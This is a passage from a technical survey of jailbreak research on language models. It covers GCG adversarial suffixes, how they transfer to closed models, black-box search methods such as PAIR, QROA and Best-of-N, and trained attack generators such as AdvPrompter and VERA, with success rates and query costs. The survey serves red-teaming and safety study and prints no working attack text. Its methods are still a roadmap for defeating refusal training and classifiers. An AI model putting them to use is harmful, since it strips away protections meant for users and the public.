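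Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. The researchers sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to these tokens, and nearly all of the attacks then failed. In 300 pairs of successful and failed attacks, they also copied the attention output at these tokens from the successful attack to the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Because the researchers changed the flow themselves, these results are good evidence that the flow causes the jailbreak in this model.

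They also measured how much of the attention output at the last fixed token comes from the suffix. If *c*ᵢ is the contribution of token *i*, and *c* is the sum of all the contributions, the suffix's share is

$$\text{share}(s) = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in s} c_i\right) \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the share of other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. Because the shares of all the tokens add up to 1, the harmful request's own share shrank. This would help explain why the topic of the request matters so little. The model can still answer the question, since the tokens of its reply can draw on the request directly.

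The evidence connecting this to universality is weaker. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's share in one of the middle-to-late layers had a correlation of 0.55 with the proportion of requests it worked on, which would account for about 30% of the variation in how the suffixes ranked. The pattern was similar when only refused attempts were counted, so the larger share is probably not just a result of success.

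Ben-Tov and colleagues then changed the search to reward attention to the suffix. The average suffix's success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest flows in the model had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of existing suffixes from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models while lowering scores on standard tests by at most 2.2 points. Capturing attention therefore seems to contribute to universality, though the uneven gains suggest that other factors matter too.

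The researchers see the request's shrinking share as a more direct view of the push away from refusal, but they haven't worked out exactly how the two are related. Their results cover only GCG suffixes on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Hand-written jailbreaks captured less of the model's attention, so they may work differently.

### One request can be enough

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix developed on one request can work on many others, even without the joint loss. They used GCG to make one suffix for each of 50 requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, 34% of the suffixes worked on the request they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were this general, so an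 attacker has to make many and pick the best.

More surprisingly, suffixes succeeded more often across all 50 requests than on the ones they were made for. A perfect search couldn't produce this result, because it would find the best suffix for each request. The researchers suggest three reasons. First, the search is erratic, and different random starting points produced suffixes of very different strength. Second, some requests reliably yield better suffixes than others. Third, the agreeing opening may be a poor objective that leaves the search stuck, so a suffix made for a different request works better. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on their own request and worked on others.

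An attacker can also use a sum to choose the best of 50 suffixes, by adding up each one's successes after the search. Zou and colleagues instead added up losses during the search. The 88% on Llama-2 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the suffix and scored it on the same 50 requests. They tested closed models on 50 new requests.

Huang, Shah and colleagues suspected that the most general suffixes were turning off refusal, so they added a term to the loss that penalises activations along the refusal direction. They developed suffixes on Llama-3 and sent the best one from each method to OpenAI's models, with one try per request. Some searches started from a human-written jailbreak.

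| Attack developed on Llama-3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| GCG with the refusal term | 22% | 22% | 30% | 86% |
| Hand-written start | 56% | 60% | 14% | 72% |
| Hand-written start with the refusal term | 76% | 86% | 52% | 90% |

The refusal term helped in every column, on models the researchers hadn't optimised against. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that refusal features matter for transfer. The test isn't clean, though, because the method also replaced the standard agreeing opening with text the model wrote with its refusals suppressed. On GPT-4o, the hand-written start made a larger difference than the refusal term, and a purely automatic search had a success rate far below the 76%.

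The 50 new requests came from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates that may inflate these figures. On the 200 requests in HarmBench, another test set, the strongest attack's success rate fell to 56% on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4. The researchers used a different judge for that test, so the change of requests may not explain the whole drop. Repeated tries with different suffixes raised the rates on both test sets.

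### Failures of transfer and the type of safety training

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested suffixes, which they call triggers, on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. They first released the paper in 2024 under the blunter title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The later version claims only that triggers don't transfer consistently, which is easier to reconcile with the successes of Zou and colleagues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, also describe transfer between models as limited and attribute this partly to unnecessary constraints in the search.

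Meade and colleagues found a large difference in jailbreak resistance between models given two kinds of safety training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies, including refusals. In preference optimisation, they use comparisons between replies to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The 2024 version of the paper describes models trained with preference optimisation as "extremely hard to jailbreak".

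One plausible reason is that a model trained only by imitation never receives a harmful reply as an example of what to avoid. It learns to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, and a strange suffix may make a request look different enough that the model doesn't refuse it. Preference optimisation can also make the harmful reply itself less likely, so a suffix has to shift the probabilities further. This would make Vicuna and Guanaco, which learned by imitation, easy to break but poor surrogates for a closed model with preference training.

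However, preference optimisation doesn't reliably stop suffixes. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on human preferences, but the best universal suffixes from Zou and colleagues and from Huang, Shah and colleagues still worked on more than 80% of requests. On Llama-3, which also had preference training, GCG suffixes made for individual requests succeeded 2% of the time, and adding the refusal term and its accompanying changes raised this to 58%. Some of the resistance that Meade and colleagues measured may therefore be due to weak search methods.

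The content of the training may matter as well as its type. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that training a model on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove only one. This may or may not also make suffixes harder to transfer.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Two earlier studies optimised images to jailbreak vision-language models, which read both pictures and text, but the images did not work on other models. Text attacks sometimes do transfer. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by where the attack enters the model. An attack on the input changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as the words of a prompt, whereas an attack on the representation changes the activations inside a particular model.

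They prove the point for two networks that give identical outputs but have different activations. The first network turns an input *x* into activations *φ*(*x*) and computes *w* · *φ*(*x*). The second transforms the activations with a matrix and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w, \qquad \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

If the attacker changes *x*, both outputs change by the same amount. If the attacker adds a vector *δ* to the activations instead, the first output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · (*Qδ*). When *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the second change is as likely to help the target as to harm it. For the best attack on the first network, the average size of the change in the second, relative to the first, is about

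$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

The result for input attacks follows from the assumption that the networks compute the same function. Real models compute only similar functions, so the researchers also ran experiments on ten image classifiers trained from different random starting points but otherwise identical. Attacks on the images worked about as well or slightly worse on classifiers they hadn't been developed on. Attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer, with some exceptions in the first layer, where the classifiers may not yet have diverged much.

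For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are optimised vectors that go into the model in place of words. These could jailbreak the model they were developed on, with results that varied between runs, but they rarely worked on other models with activations of the same size. The comparison with text attacks used results from Zou and colleagues, so some of the difference between the two kinds of attack could come from using different models and judges.

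Gupta and colleagues tested vision-language models in which an adapter turns each image into vectors and passes them to the language model. They therefore class image attacks as attacks on the representation, and text suffixes as attacks on the input. Their text suffixes transferred to some of these models. Image attacks could also transfer, but only when the two models represented images similarly enough.

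This account is compatible with the evidence on refusal directions. Each model turns the same suffix into its own activations, so one suffix can push two models away from refusal even if their refusal directions differ. The experiments in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* had to map the direction from one model to the other before removing it. Gupta and colleagues explain why suffixes can transfer, but their theory doesn't predict which ones will.

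### Transfer from open models in 2026

An attacker should get better transfer by using more varied surrogates, since a suffix that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. GCG makes this difficult because its gradients are tied to one vocabulary, and different model families split text into different tokens. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which avoids this problem. RAILS makes random changes to a suffix and scores the result on each open model, using that model's own tokens and probabilities. It then adds up the losses, giving more weight to the models that the suffix doesn't yet break.

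The RAILS suffixes had a success rate of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, all closed models. GCG's rates were 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%, so the improvement on GPT-4 Turbo was small. RAILS makes new suffixes for each request and sends up to 20 of them to the target. The results therefore show transfer between models, but they don't show that one suffix works on many requests.

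In RAILS, adding Llama-3 to the surrogate models raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. All the RAILS results on closed models correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 41 requests. If the test set had 41 requests, the increase was from five successes to nine, which is weak evidence that a variety of surrogates helps.

Nurlanov and colleagues also found signs of overfitting. Longer suffixes worked better on the surrogate, while shorter ones worked better on the closed models. Choosing suffixes only by their loss worked poorly, because a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse. On Llama-2, the basic search succeeded on 42% of requests. The full method, which keeps a varied set of candidates and checks the surrogate's complete replies to them, succeeded on about 80%.

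The three closed targets date from 2023 and 2024. In the test, suffixes from open models could still break those older systems, but closed models in late 2026 have had newer safety training and often run behind separate classifiers.

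## How can an attack be improved from replies alone?

An attacker can also develop an attack directly on the closed model by sending it inputs and using the replies to choose the next ones. Researchers automated this in several ways between 2023 and 2025. They tested their programs on models that companies have since replaced, so the success rates in this section apply only to those older models. The resources the attacks required are still informative, because anyone attacking a current model has to learn from replies in the same way.

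### Propose, test, score, keep

Most of these programs propose an attack text, send it to the target, score the reply, and keep the text if it scored better than earlier ones. They then propose changes to the texts they kept and repeat the process. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues worked this way, using token probabilities as the score. An attacker who sees only replies has to base the score on the wording of the replies.

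If the program tests an attack text *a* on *k* inputs, its average score is

$$\hat S(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i, r_i)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reply to request *x*ᵢ and *f* is the score that a judge or formula gives it. When all *k* tests use the same request, the loop finds an attack for that request only. When they use different requests, a text can score well only by working on many of them, so the loop searches for a universal attack. If *f* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average is an estimate of the text's breadth. The drawback is that every candidate costs *k* queries.

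### Searching for one text that works on many requests

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used a genetic algorithm to search for a universal suffix. The algorithm starts with random strings of tokens. In each round, it favours higher-scoring strings, joins pieces of them together, and makes a few random substitutions.

The researchers scored each suffix with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how similar the target's reply was to an agreeing reply and averaged the similarity over 50 requests. One refusal can be closer to agreement than another, so the score gives the search some guidance before any suffix succeeds. The smallest search scored 10 suffixes on 50 requests in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 50,000 queries.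 The largest used 150,000 queries and did no better overall.

The reported success rates on new requests were 91% to 98% for Vicuna-7B and 96% to 99.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, depending on the settings. These figures are probably much too high. The judge counted a reply as a success if it opened with a fixed agreeing phrase and contained none of a few refusal phrases, which is close to what the search optimized for. One reply that the paper presents as a success answers a request about poisoning a water supply with advice on spraying for pests. The researchers had also instructed the models to open with the agreeing phrase if they knew the answer, which may be why Llama-2 passed the test on 16.3% of requests even without a suffix. They didn't test any closed models.

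*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) tries to make better use of each query. A suffix of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible values, so a search can test only a tiny fraction. QROA trains a small neural network to predict the scores of untested suffixes. In each round, the program makes many variants of a promising suffix and sends the target only those with the best predictions. A classifier then rates how harmful each reply is, and the ratings improve the network's later predictions. The program also gives some preference to suffixes it has little data on, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre one.

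The basic version of QROA uses up to 30,000 queries to make a suffix for one request. It succeeded on 92% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% with GPT-4o mini, where it reached 24% after 5,000 queries. The universal version averages the rating over 20 requests. On 50 new requests, its suffixes had success rates of 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% on GPT-4 Turbo and 44% on GPT-4o mini.

These rates are generous because they count a request as broken if the suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials. A 92% rate therefore guarantees success on only about 18% of single tries. The paper also describes the universal test as one query per request, which is hard to reconcile with repeated trials. Still, the results are on closed models and use a better judge than Open Sesame's. On Llama-2, QROA's universal suffix reached only 25%, while Open Sesame reported at least 96%. The different judges and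 Open Sesame's extra instruction probably explain much of that gap.

### Finding a new attack for each request

Random changes to a string of tokens rarely produce readable text. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had a language model write the attack instead. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), has four steps:

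1. An attacker model writes a disguised version of the harmful request, for example as a role-play.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads its own attempt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new version.

A refusal often includes a reason, so the attacker model may learn more from it than from a verdict alone. PAIR ran 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 73% of requests with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average.

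The smallest Open Sesame search used 50,000 queries, enough to run PAIR on 555 requests. A universal search therefore saves queries only if the attacker has a very long list of requests or if many people reuse the result.

PAIR seems to gain little from refusals. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, so they used many short conversations. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama-2 and got only two more successes after the third round. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to drift from the original question towards one the target would answer. Much of PAIR's success may therefore come from the variety of its opening attempts.

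*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that involves no learning. A program randomly changes the spelling and capitalization of a request, sends it, and repeats until an automated judge flags a reply as a success or the program reaches its limit on tries. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose optional safety filter the researchers had turned off. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers read every flagged reply, which makes these figures more credible than most, although they counted partly complete replies as successes.

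Many requests needed far fewer tries. With 100 tries each, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-4o, for $9 in fees, and on 41% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But successful texts worked only about 30% of the time on average when sent again. Each success depends partly on a lucky variation and partly on a lucky reply, so sharing a successful text gives others much less than a working jailbreak.

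Hughes and colleagues also found that they could predict the success rate at large budgets from small ones. The rate after *N* tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

If *b* were 0.3, ten times as many tries would raise a 50% success rate to about 71%. Forecasts based on 1,000 tries had an average error of 4.6 percentage points at the full budget. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues against a fixed power law, saying that the exponent changes as *N* grows because requests differ in how hard they are to break. In his model, failures disappear faster at large budgets than a fixed power law predicts. That would fit Hughes and colleagues' observation that their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of his experiments he added noise inside the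 model, which an attacker of a closed model can't do. Both accounts can fit the data over a tenfold increase in tries, but a company that extends the power law much further may underestimate the attack.

The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What guides the search | Queries | Closed models tested | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Sesame, by Lapid and colleagues | Similarity of replies to an agreeing one | 50,000 to 150,000 in total | None | One text for many requests |
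| QROA, by Jawad and colleagues | Harmfulness ratings, and predictions from them | Up to 30,000 per request in the basic version | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | A new text for each request, or one for many in the universal version |
| PAIR, by Chao and colleagues | The text of each reply and the judge's verdict | Up to 90 per request | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2.1 | A new text for each request |
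| Best-of-N, by Hughes and colleagues | Nothing, as the judge only decides when to stop | Up to 10,000 per request | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Claude 3 and 3.5 models, two Gemini 1.5 models | A new text for each request |

PAIR can also search for universal texts if it scores them on several requests at once. Hughes and colleagues built a version that writes an opening passage and tests it on four requests at a time. This didn't work on the Claude models with text requests, so for those they used many-shot jailbreaking, a long passage of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On its own, the passage worked on only 6.3% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined it with random variation, they needed 274 tries per request to reach a 74% success rate, compared with about 6,000 without the passage. A universal text that rarely works in a single try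 can therefore eliminate most of the queries a persistent attacker would otherwise need.

### Why scoring is the bottleneck

When a model refuses nearly everything, most changes to an attack seem to have the same effect. Suppose a change doubles the chance of success from 2% to 4%. If the attacker tests each version 30 times, the original has a 55% chance of failing every time, and the changed version has a 29% chance.

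A standard formula gives the number of trials needed to tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 4%, the attacker needs about 1,140 trials of each version, or 2,280 in total, to judge a single change. The number depends heavily on how often the attack already works:

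| Success rates to compare | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | about 11,700 |

An attack is therefore hardest to improve when it has just begun to work. This also explains why simply repeating an attack works so well. An attacker with a 2% chance per try needs 50 tries on average to get one harmful answer, and doesn't need to know which version of the text is better. Someone who wants a universal text does have to compare versions.

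A search can use fewer trials than the formula suggests because it doesn't have to judge every change correctly, but it will then keep some texts that succeeded only by chance. To limit this, QROA tests its best candidates 30 times and keeps those that clearly exceed a 20% success rate. At its significance level, about one in ten texts with a true rate of exactly 20% would still pass. Some methods also get more information from each reply. Open Sesame's similarity score can distinguish between two refusals, QROA's network combines evidence from similar suffixes, and PAIR's attacker model can use the target's objection.

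Errors by the judge make the problem much worse. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as PAIR's judge. In a test on 100 replies labelled by experts, it wrongly flagged 7% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 replies to a text that works 2% of the time, it would flag about 11 real successes and 69 failures. The text would appear to work 7.9% of the time, and one that really works 4% of the time would appear to work 8.8% of the time. To tell them apart, the attacker would need about 14,000 trials of each. Plain refusals are easier to judge than the replies in that test, so the real error rate would probably be lower, but even a few false alarms can outnumber rare successes.

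### Borrowing a score from open models

Sabbaghi and colleagues blamed PAIR's lack of progress on its yes-or-no verdicts and looked for a more informative score. They used the loss from attacks such as GCG. This loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. An attacker model writes a batch of candidate texts, and the program ranks them by their loss. A second language model explains why the better candidates may have worked, and a third uses the explanation to rewrite the attacker's instructions. The search keeps the most promising sets of instructions and returns to an older one if the new ones do worse.

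The better score seems to make up for a weaker attacker model. With Vicuna writing the attacks on Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests and the new method on 64%. The new method also uses more computation and extra language models, so the score may not account for the whole difference.

Closed models often don't provide the probabilities needed to compute this loss, so the researchers computed it on open surrogate models. They compared two ways of attacking the closed model. In a one-shot transfer, they sent it only the candidate that scored best on the surrogate. In a multi-shot transfer, they sent it every candidate from the search, by default 240 texts per request. The table gives the share of 50 requests that succeeded. Ranges cover three surrogates, each used alone.

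| Target | PAIR | One-shot, one surrogate | Multi-shot, one surrogate | Multi-shot, three surrogates together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 12–18% | 54–66% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |

Multi-shot transfer works because the surrogate's ranking only roughly predicts which candidates will succeed on the target. The top-ranked candidate on Llama-2 may fail on GPT-4o while a lower-ranked one succeeds. Part of the improvement also comes from sending 240 texts instead of one. Comparing one surrogate with three is more informative, since both use multi-shot transfer. Using three raised the success rate considerably on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two most resistant models in the table, but made little difference or lowered it on the others.

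With only 50 requests, some of these differences are noise. When Llama-2 was the surrogate, the full set of candidates broke three requests on o1-preview, while the best candidate alone broke five. The full set includes the best candidate, so it should have done at least as well. The attack also has to start again for each new request, so it doesn't produce a universal text.

### Universal attacks on frontier models

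In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues wrote that "no black-box method exists to generate universal jailbreaks" that work on large frontier models. They therefore considered transfer from open models a major vulnerability, though they acknowledged that methods such as PAIR could find attacks for single requests.

The claim was defensible only with its qualifiers. QROA had reported a universal suffix for GPT-4 Turbo, once one of the most capable models, but its measure of success required the suffix to work only one time in five. The random ciphers of Huang and colleagues worked on most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they needed repeated tries and a human-designed template. Neither result showed that a program could use replies alone to produce one text that worked reliably on the strongest models of 2025. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* made the claim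 out of date for classifier safeguards, with an automated attack that needs only the classifier's decision to allow or block each input.

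## What is a learned attack generator, and how is it trained?

A learned attack generator is a model trained to write jailbreaks. Given a harmful request, it writes an attack, and it can write a different one on each run. Most of the search methods from 2023 to 2025 had to start again for every new request, and the rest looked for a single text that worked on many. A generator moves most of this effort into training. PAIR also uses a language model to write attacks, but that model was not trained for the task and carries nothing over from one request to the next.

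### From one text to a model that writes texts

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, describe the change as a move from one optimisation problem to another. As before, someone looking for a universal text wants the one with the lowest total loss over a set of requests *D*. Someone training a generator instead adjusts its parameters *θ*, so that the texts *g*_θ(*x*) it writes for the different requests have the lowest total loss, where *L*(*x*, *a*) is the loss of attack text *a* on request *x*:

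$$\min_\theta \sum_{x \in D} L(x, g_\theta(x))$$

A universal text is the special case of a generator that writes the same text for every request. A perfectly trained generator would therefore do at least as well as the best universal text on the training requests. In practice, training is imperfect, and a fixed text sometimes works better than a trained generator.

With a generator, universality belongs to the model and not to any text it writes. The breadth of a generator is its average success over requests and over the attacks it might write for each one:

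$$B(q_\theta, M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[s(a, x, M)\right]$$

Here *q*_θ(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the generator writes *a* when given *x*, and *s* is the chance of success on the target *M*, as before. As with any attack, the requests in *D* must be new to the generator.

A generator can also fit each attack to its request, writing one suffix for a question about fraud and another for a question about chemistry, whereas a fixed suffix has to work for both. Paulus and colleagues call the approach amortised optimisation, because the attacker does the hard search once, during training, and each later attack takes little computation. They note that Perez and colleagues had already used one language model to attack another in 2022. That work looked for any input that provoked an offensive reply, whereas AdvPrompter has to get the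 target model to answer a particular request.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

An attacker wants the generator's texts to succeed, to read like ordinary language, and to differ from one another. The second goal matters because a simple filter can catch gibberish. The third matters because twenty copies of a failed attack are no better than one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, combine the three goals in one objective. In slightly more general notation, the generator should maximise

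$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log S(a, x) + \beta_2 \log p_0(a) - \beta_1 \log q_\theta(a \mid x)\right]$$

*S*(*a*, *x*) is the probability that the target's reply to *a* counts as a success on request *x*. *p*₀(*a*) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write *a*, so the second term penalises unnatural text. The average of −log *q*_θ is the generator's entropy, which is higher when it spreads its probability over many texts, so the third term rewards variety. The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much variety and naturalness count relative to success.

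The same objective follows from a question in probability. Suppose someone picks texts at random from ordinary writing, sends each to the target, and keeps only those that produce the harmful behaviour. How likely is each text to be among those kept? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$p(a \mid \text{success}, x) = \frac{S(a, x)\,p_0(a)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a} S(a, x)\,p_0(a)$$

This is the posterior distribution over attacks. *p*₀ is the prior, which describes the texts before anyone knows which ones succeed, and *S* is the likelihood. Nobody can compute *Z*, because the sum runs over every possible text. Variational inference avoids the sum by training a model *q* to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log *q* minus the log of the other distribution, and is zero only when the two are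 identical. Substituting the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{success}, x)\right) = \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\left[\log S(a, x) + \log p_0(a) - \log q(a \mid x)\right]$$

*Z* doesn't depend on *q*, so training can shrink the distance only by raising the expectation on the right. That expectation is the objective above with both weights set to 1.

If the weights are equal but not 1, the last two terms of the objective become a single penalty, *β* times the KL divergence between the generator and ordinary language. The best possible generator is then

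$$q^*(a \mid x) \propto p_0(a)\,S(a, x)^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller *β* raises the success rate to a higher power, which concentrates the generator on the texts that work best. Suppose, for illustration, that only three texts exist:

| Text | Share of ordinary writing | Success rate | Share of attacks at *β* = 1 | Share of attacks at *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 14% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 71% | 2% |
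| C | 1% | 90% | 14% | 98% |

At *β* = 1, the generator succeeds on about 49% of single tries and uses all three texts. At *β* = 0.1, it succeeds on about 89% but writes almost nothing except text C, so it becomes nearly useless if the company blocks that text.

### AdvPrompter

AdvPrompter, developed at Meta, learns by imitating attacks that a search has found. Its training alternates between two steps. In the search step, a program builds a suffix for each training request one token at a time. The generator proposes likely next tokens, and the program favours those that make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing while keeping the suffix natural to read. In the learning step, the generator trains on the suffixes the search found. As the generator improves, it proposes better tokens for the next search.

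The search needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so the method is grey-box. Paulus and colleagues trained the generator on open models, where those probabilities are always available. They tested it on 104 AdvBench requests it hadn't seen, checking responses for refusal phrases to judge success. The table compares it with universal suffixes from GCG and from AutoDAN, a search designed to produce readable text. Each cell gives the success rate with one try and with ten.

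| Target | AdvPrompter | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% / 87.5% | 36.7% / 82.7% | 63.2% / 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% / 96.1% | 46.2% / 99.0% | 51.9% / 86.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% / 7.7% | 1.0% / 2.1% | 1.0% / 2.1% |

On Vicuna, a universal suffix from AutoDAN worked almost twice as often on a single try as a suffix the generator wrote for the specific request. The generator caught up only with repeated tries, but it can write a new suffix in a second or two. Its suffixes were also more readable than GCG's. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and the generator's suffixes for Vicuna averaged 12, compared with about 91,000 for GCG's.

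On Llama-2, the generator did much better after first training on attacks against another model, reaching a success rate of 12.5% with one try and 46.1% with ten. The comparison with GCG on this model is doubtful because two teams got very different results with GCG. Zou and colleagues reported a universal GCG suffix that worked on 84 of 100 requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Paulus and colleagues got 2.1% in ten tries. At least some of that gap must come from how the two teams ran the attack or the model.

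### Investigator models

Li and colleagues call their generators investigators because they can look for any behaviour someone describes, including factual errors. It is hard to work out which prompt would produce a given reply, so they first train the investigator as a reverse model, which predicts the prompt from the target's reply. The training data is easy to collect, because the researchers only have to send the target many ordinary prompts and record its replies. This step needs no successful attacks, and it teaches the investigator what kinds of prompts lead to what kinds of replies.

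The next stage is preference learning, which here compares prompts instead of replies. The investigator writes several prompts for the same desired reply, and training favours those for which the target assigns that reply a higher probability. The last stage, based on an optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe, trains further versions of the investigator. Each version is penalised for writing prompts that earlier versions were likely to write, so it has to find another approach. The final generator is a mixture of all the versions.

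The researchers tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, mainly against Llama-3.1 8B, an open model. For each request, the investigator wrote 25 candidates and the program chose among them using the target's probabilities. GPT-4 judged success using a rubric from the PAIR paper, which the researchers acknowledge produces some false positives. The reverse model alone succeeded on 42% of requests. Preference learning raised this to between 98% and 100%, depending on the table in the paper.

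Some of the reverse model's training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, which may have included jailbreaks written by people. When the researchers replaced these prompts with synthetic ones, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 requests, so copying human jailbreaks can't fully explain its success. Investigators also don't have to be large, since one with a billion parameters, an eighth of the target's size, succeeded on 84% of requests.

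The investigator also got Llama-3.1 8B to produce 98.8% of 574 harmful sentences word for word, compared with 2.6% for the reverse model. It did this mainly by putting the sentence in the prompt and telling Llama to repeat it. This could help an attacker who wants an exact output, but it gives them no new information, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

### VERA

AdvPrompter and the investigators both need the target's probabilities, but *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) needs only its text replies. It starts from the same Bayesian objective but replaces the likelihood *S* with a judge's score between 0 and 1 for one reply. The generator writes a batch of attacks, the target replies, and the judge scores the replies. Training then makes the attacks whose replies scored high more likely, after allowing for the terms for naturalness and variety.

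The researchers tested VERA on the 400 requests in HarmBench, using HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. VERA's average success rate across eight models was 50.5%, compared with 36.3% for PAIR and 40.9% for the best earlier black-box method in their comparison. VERA's rate ranged from 10.8% on Llama-2-7B to 72.0% on Orca-2-7B, and was near the average on the two closed models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

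Training raised the success rate beyond what extra attempts alone achieved. In a smaller test, the researchers froze the generator, let it write as many attacks as the trained version had written, and kept the best one for each request. The frozen generator succeeded on 48.5% of requests, compared with 94.0% for the trained version.

However, VERA trains a separate generator for each harmful request, and in the main method training stops as soon as one attack succeeds. On HarmBench, VERA was therefore closer to PAIR than to a generator that an attacker trains once and reuses for other requests. It can still spread the training effort over many attacks for the same request. When each method had about 20 minutes per request on Vicuna-7B, VERA produced more than five times as many successful attacks as GPTFuzzer, which modifies human-written templates. It also sent more queries to the target,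 which an attacker of a commercial service would want to avoid. *VERA-V* (2025) applies the same approach to pairs of texts and images to attack vision-language models.

The table summarises the three designs.

| Design | What the generator learns from | Access to the target | What one generator covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter, by Paulus and colleagues | Suffixes that a search finds with its help | Token probabilities | Any request |
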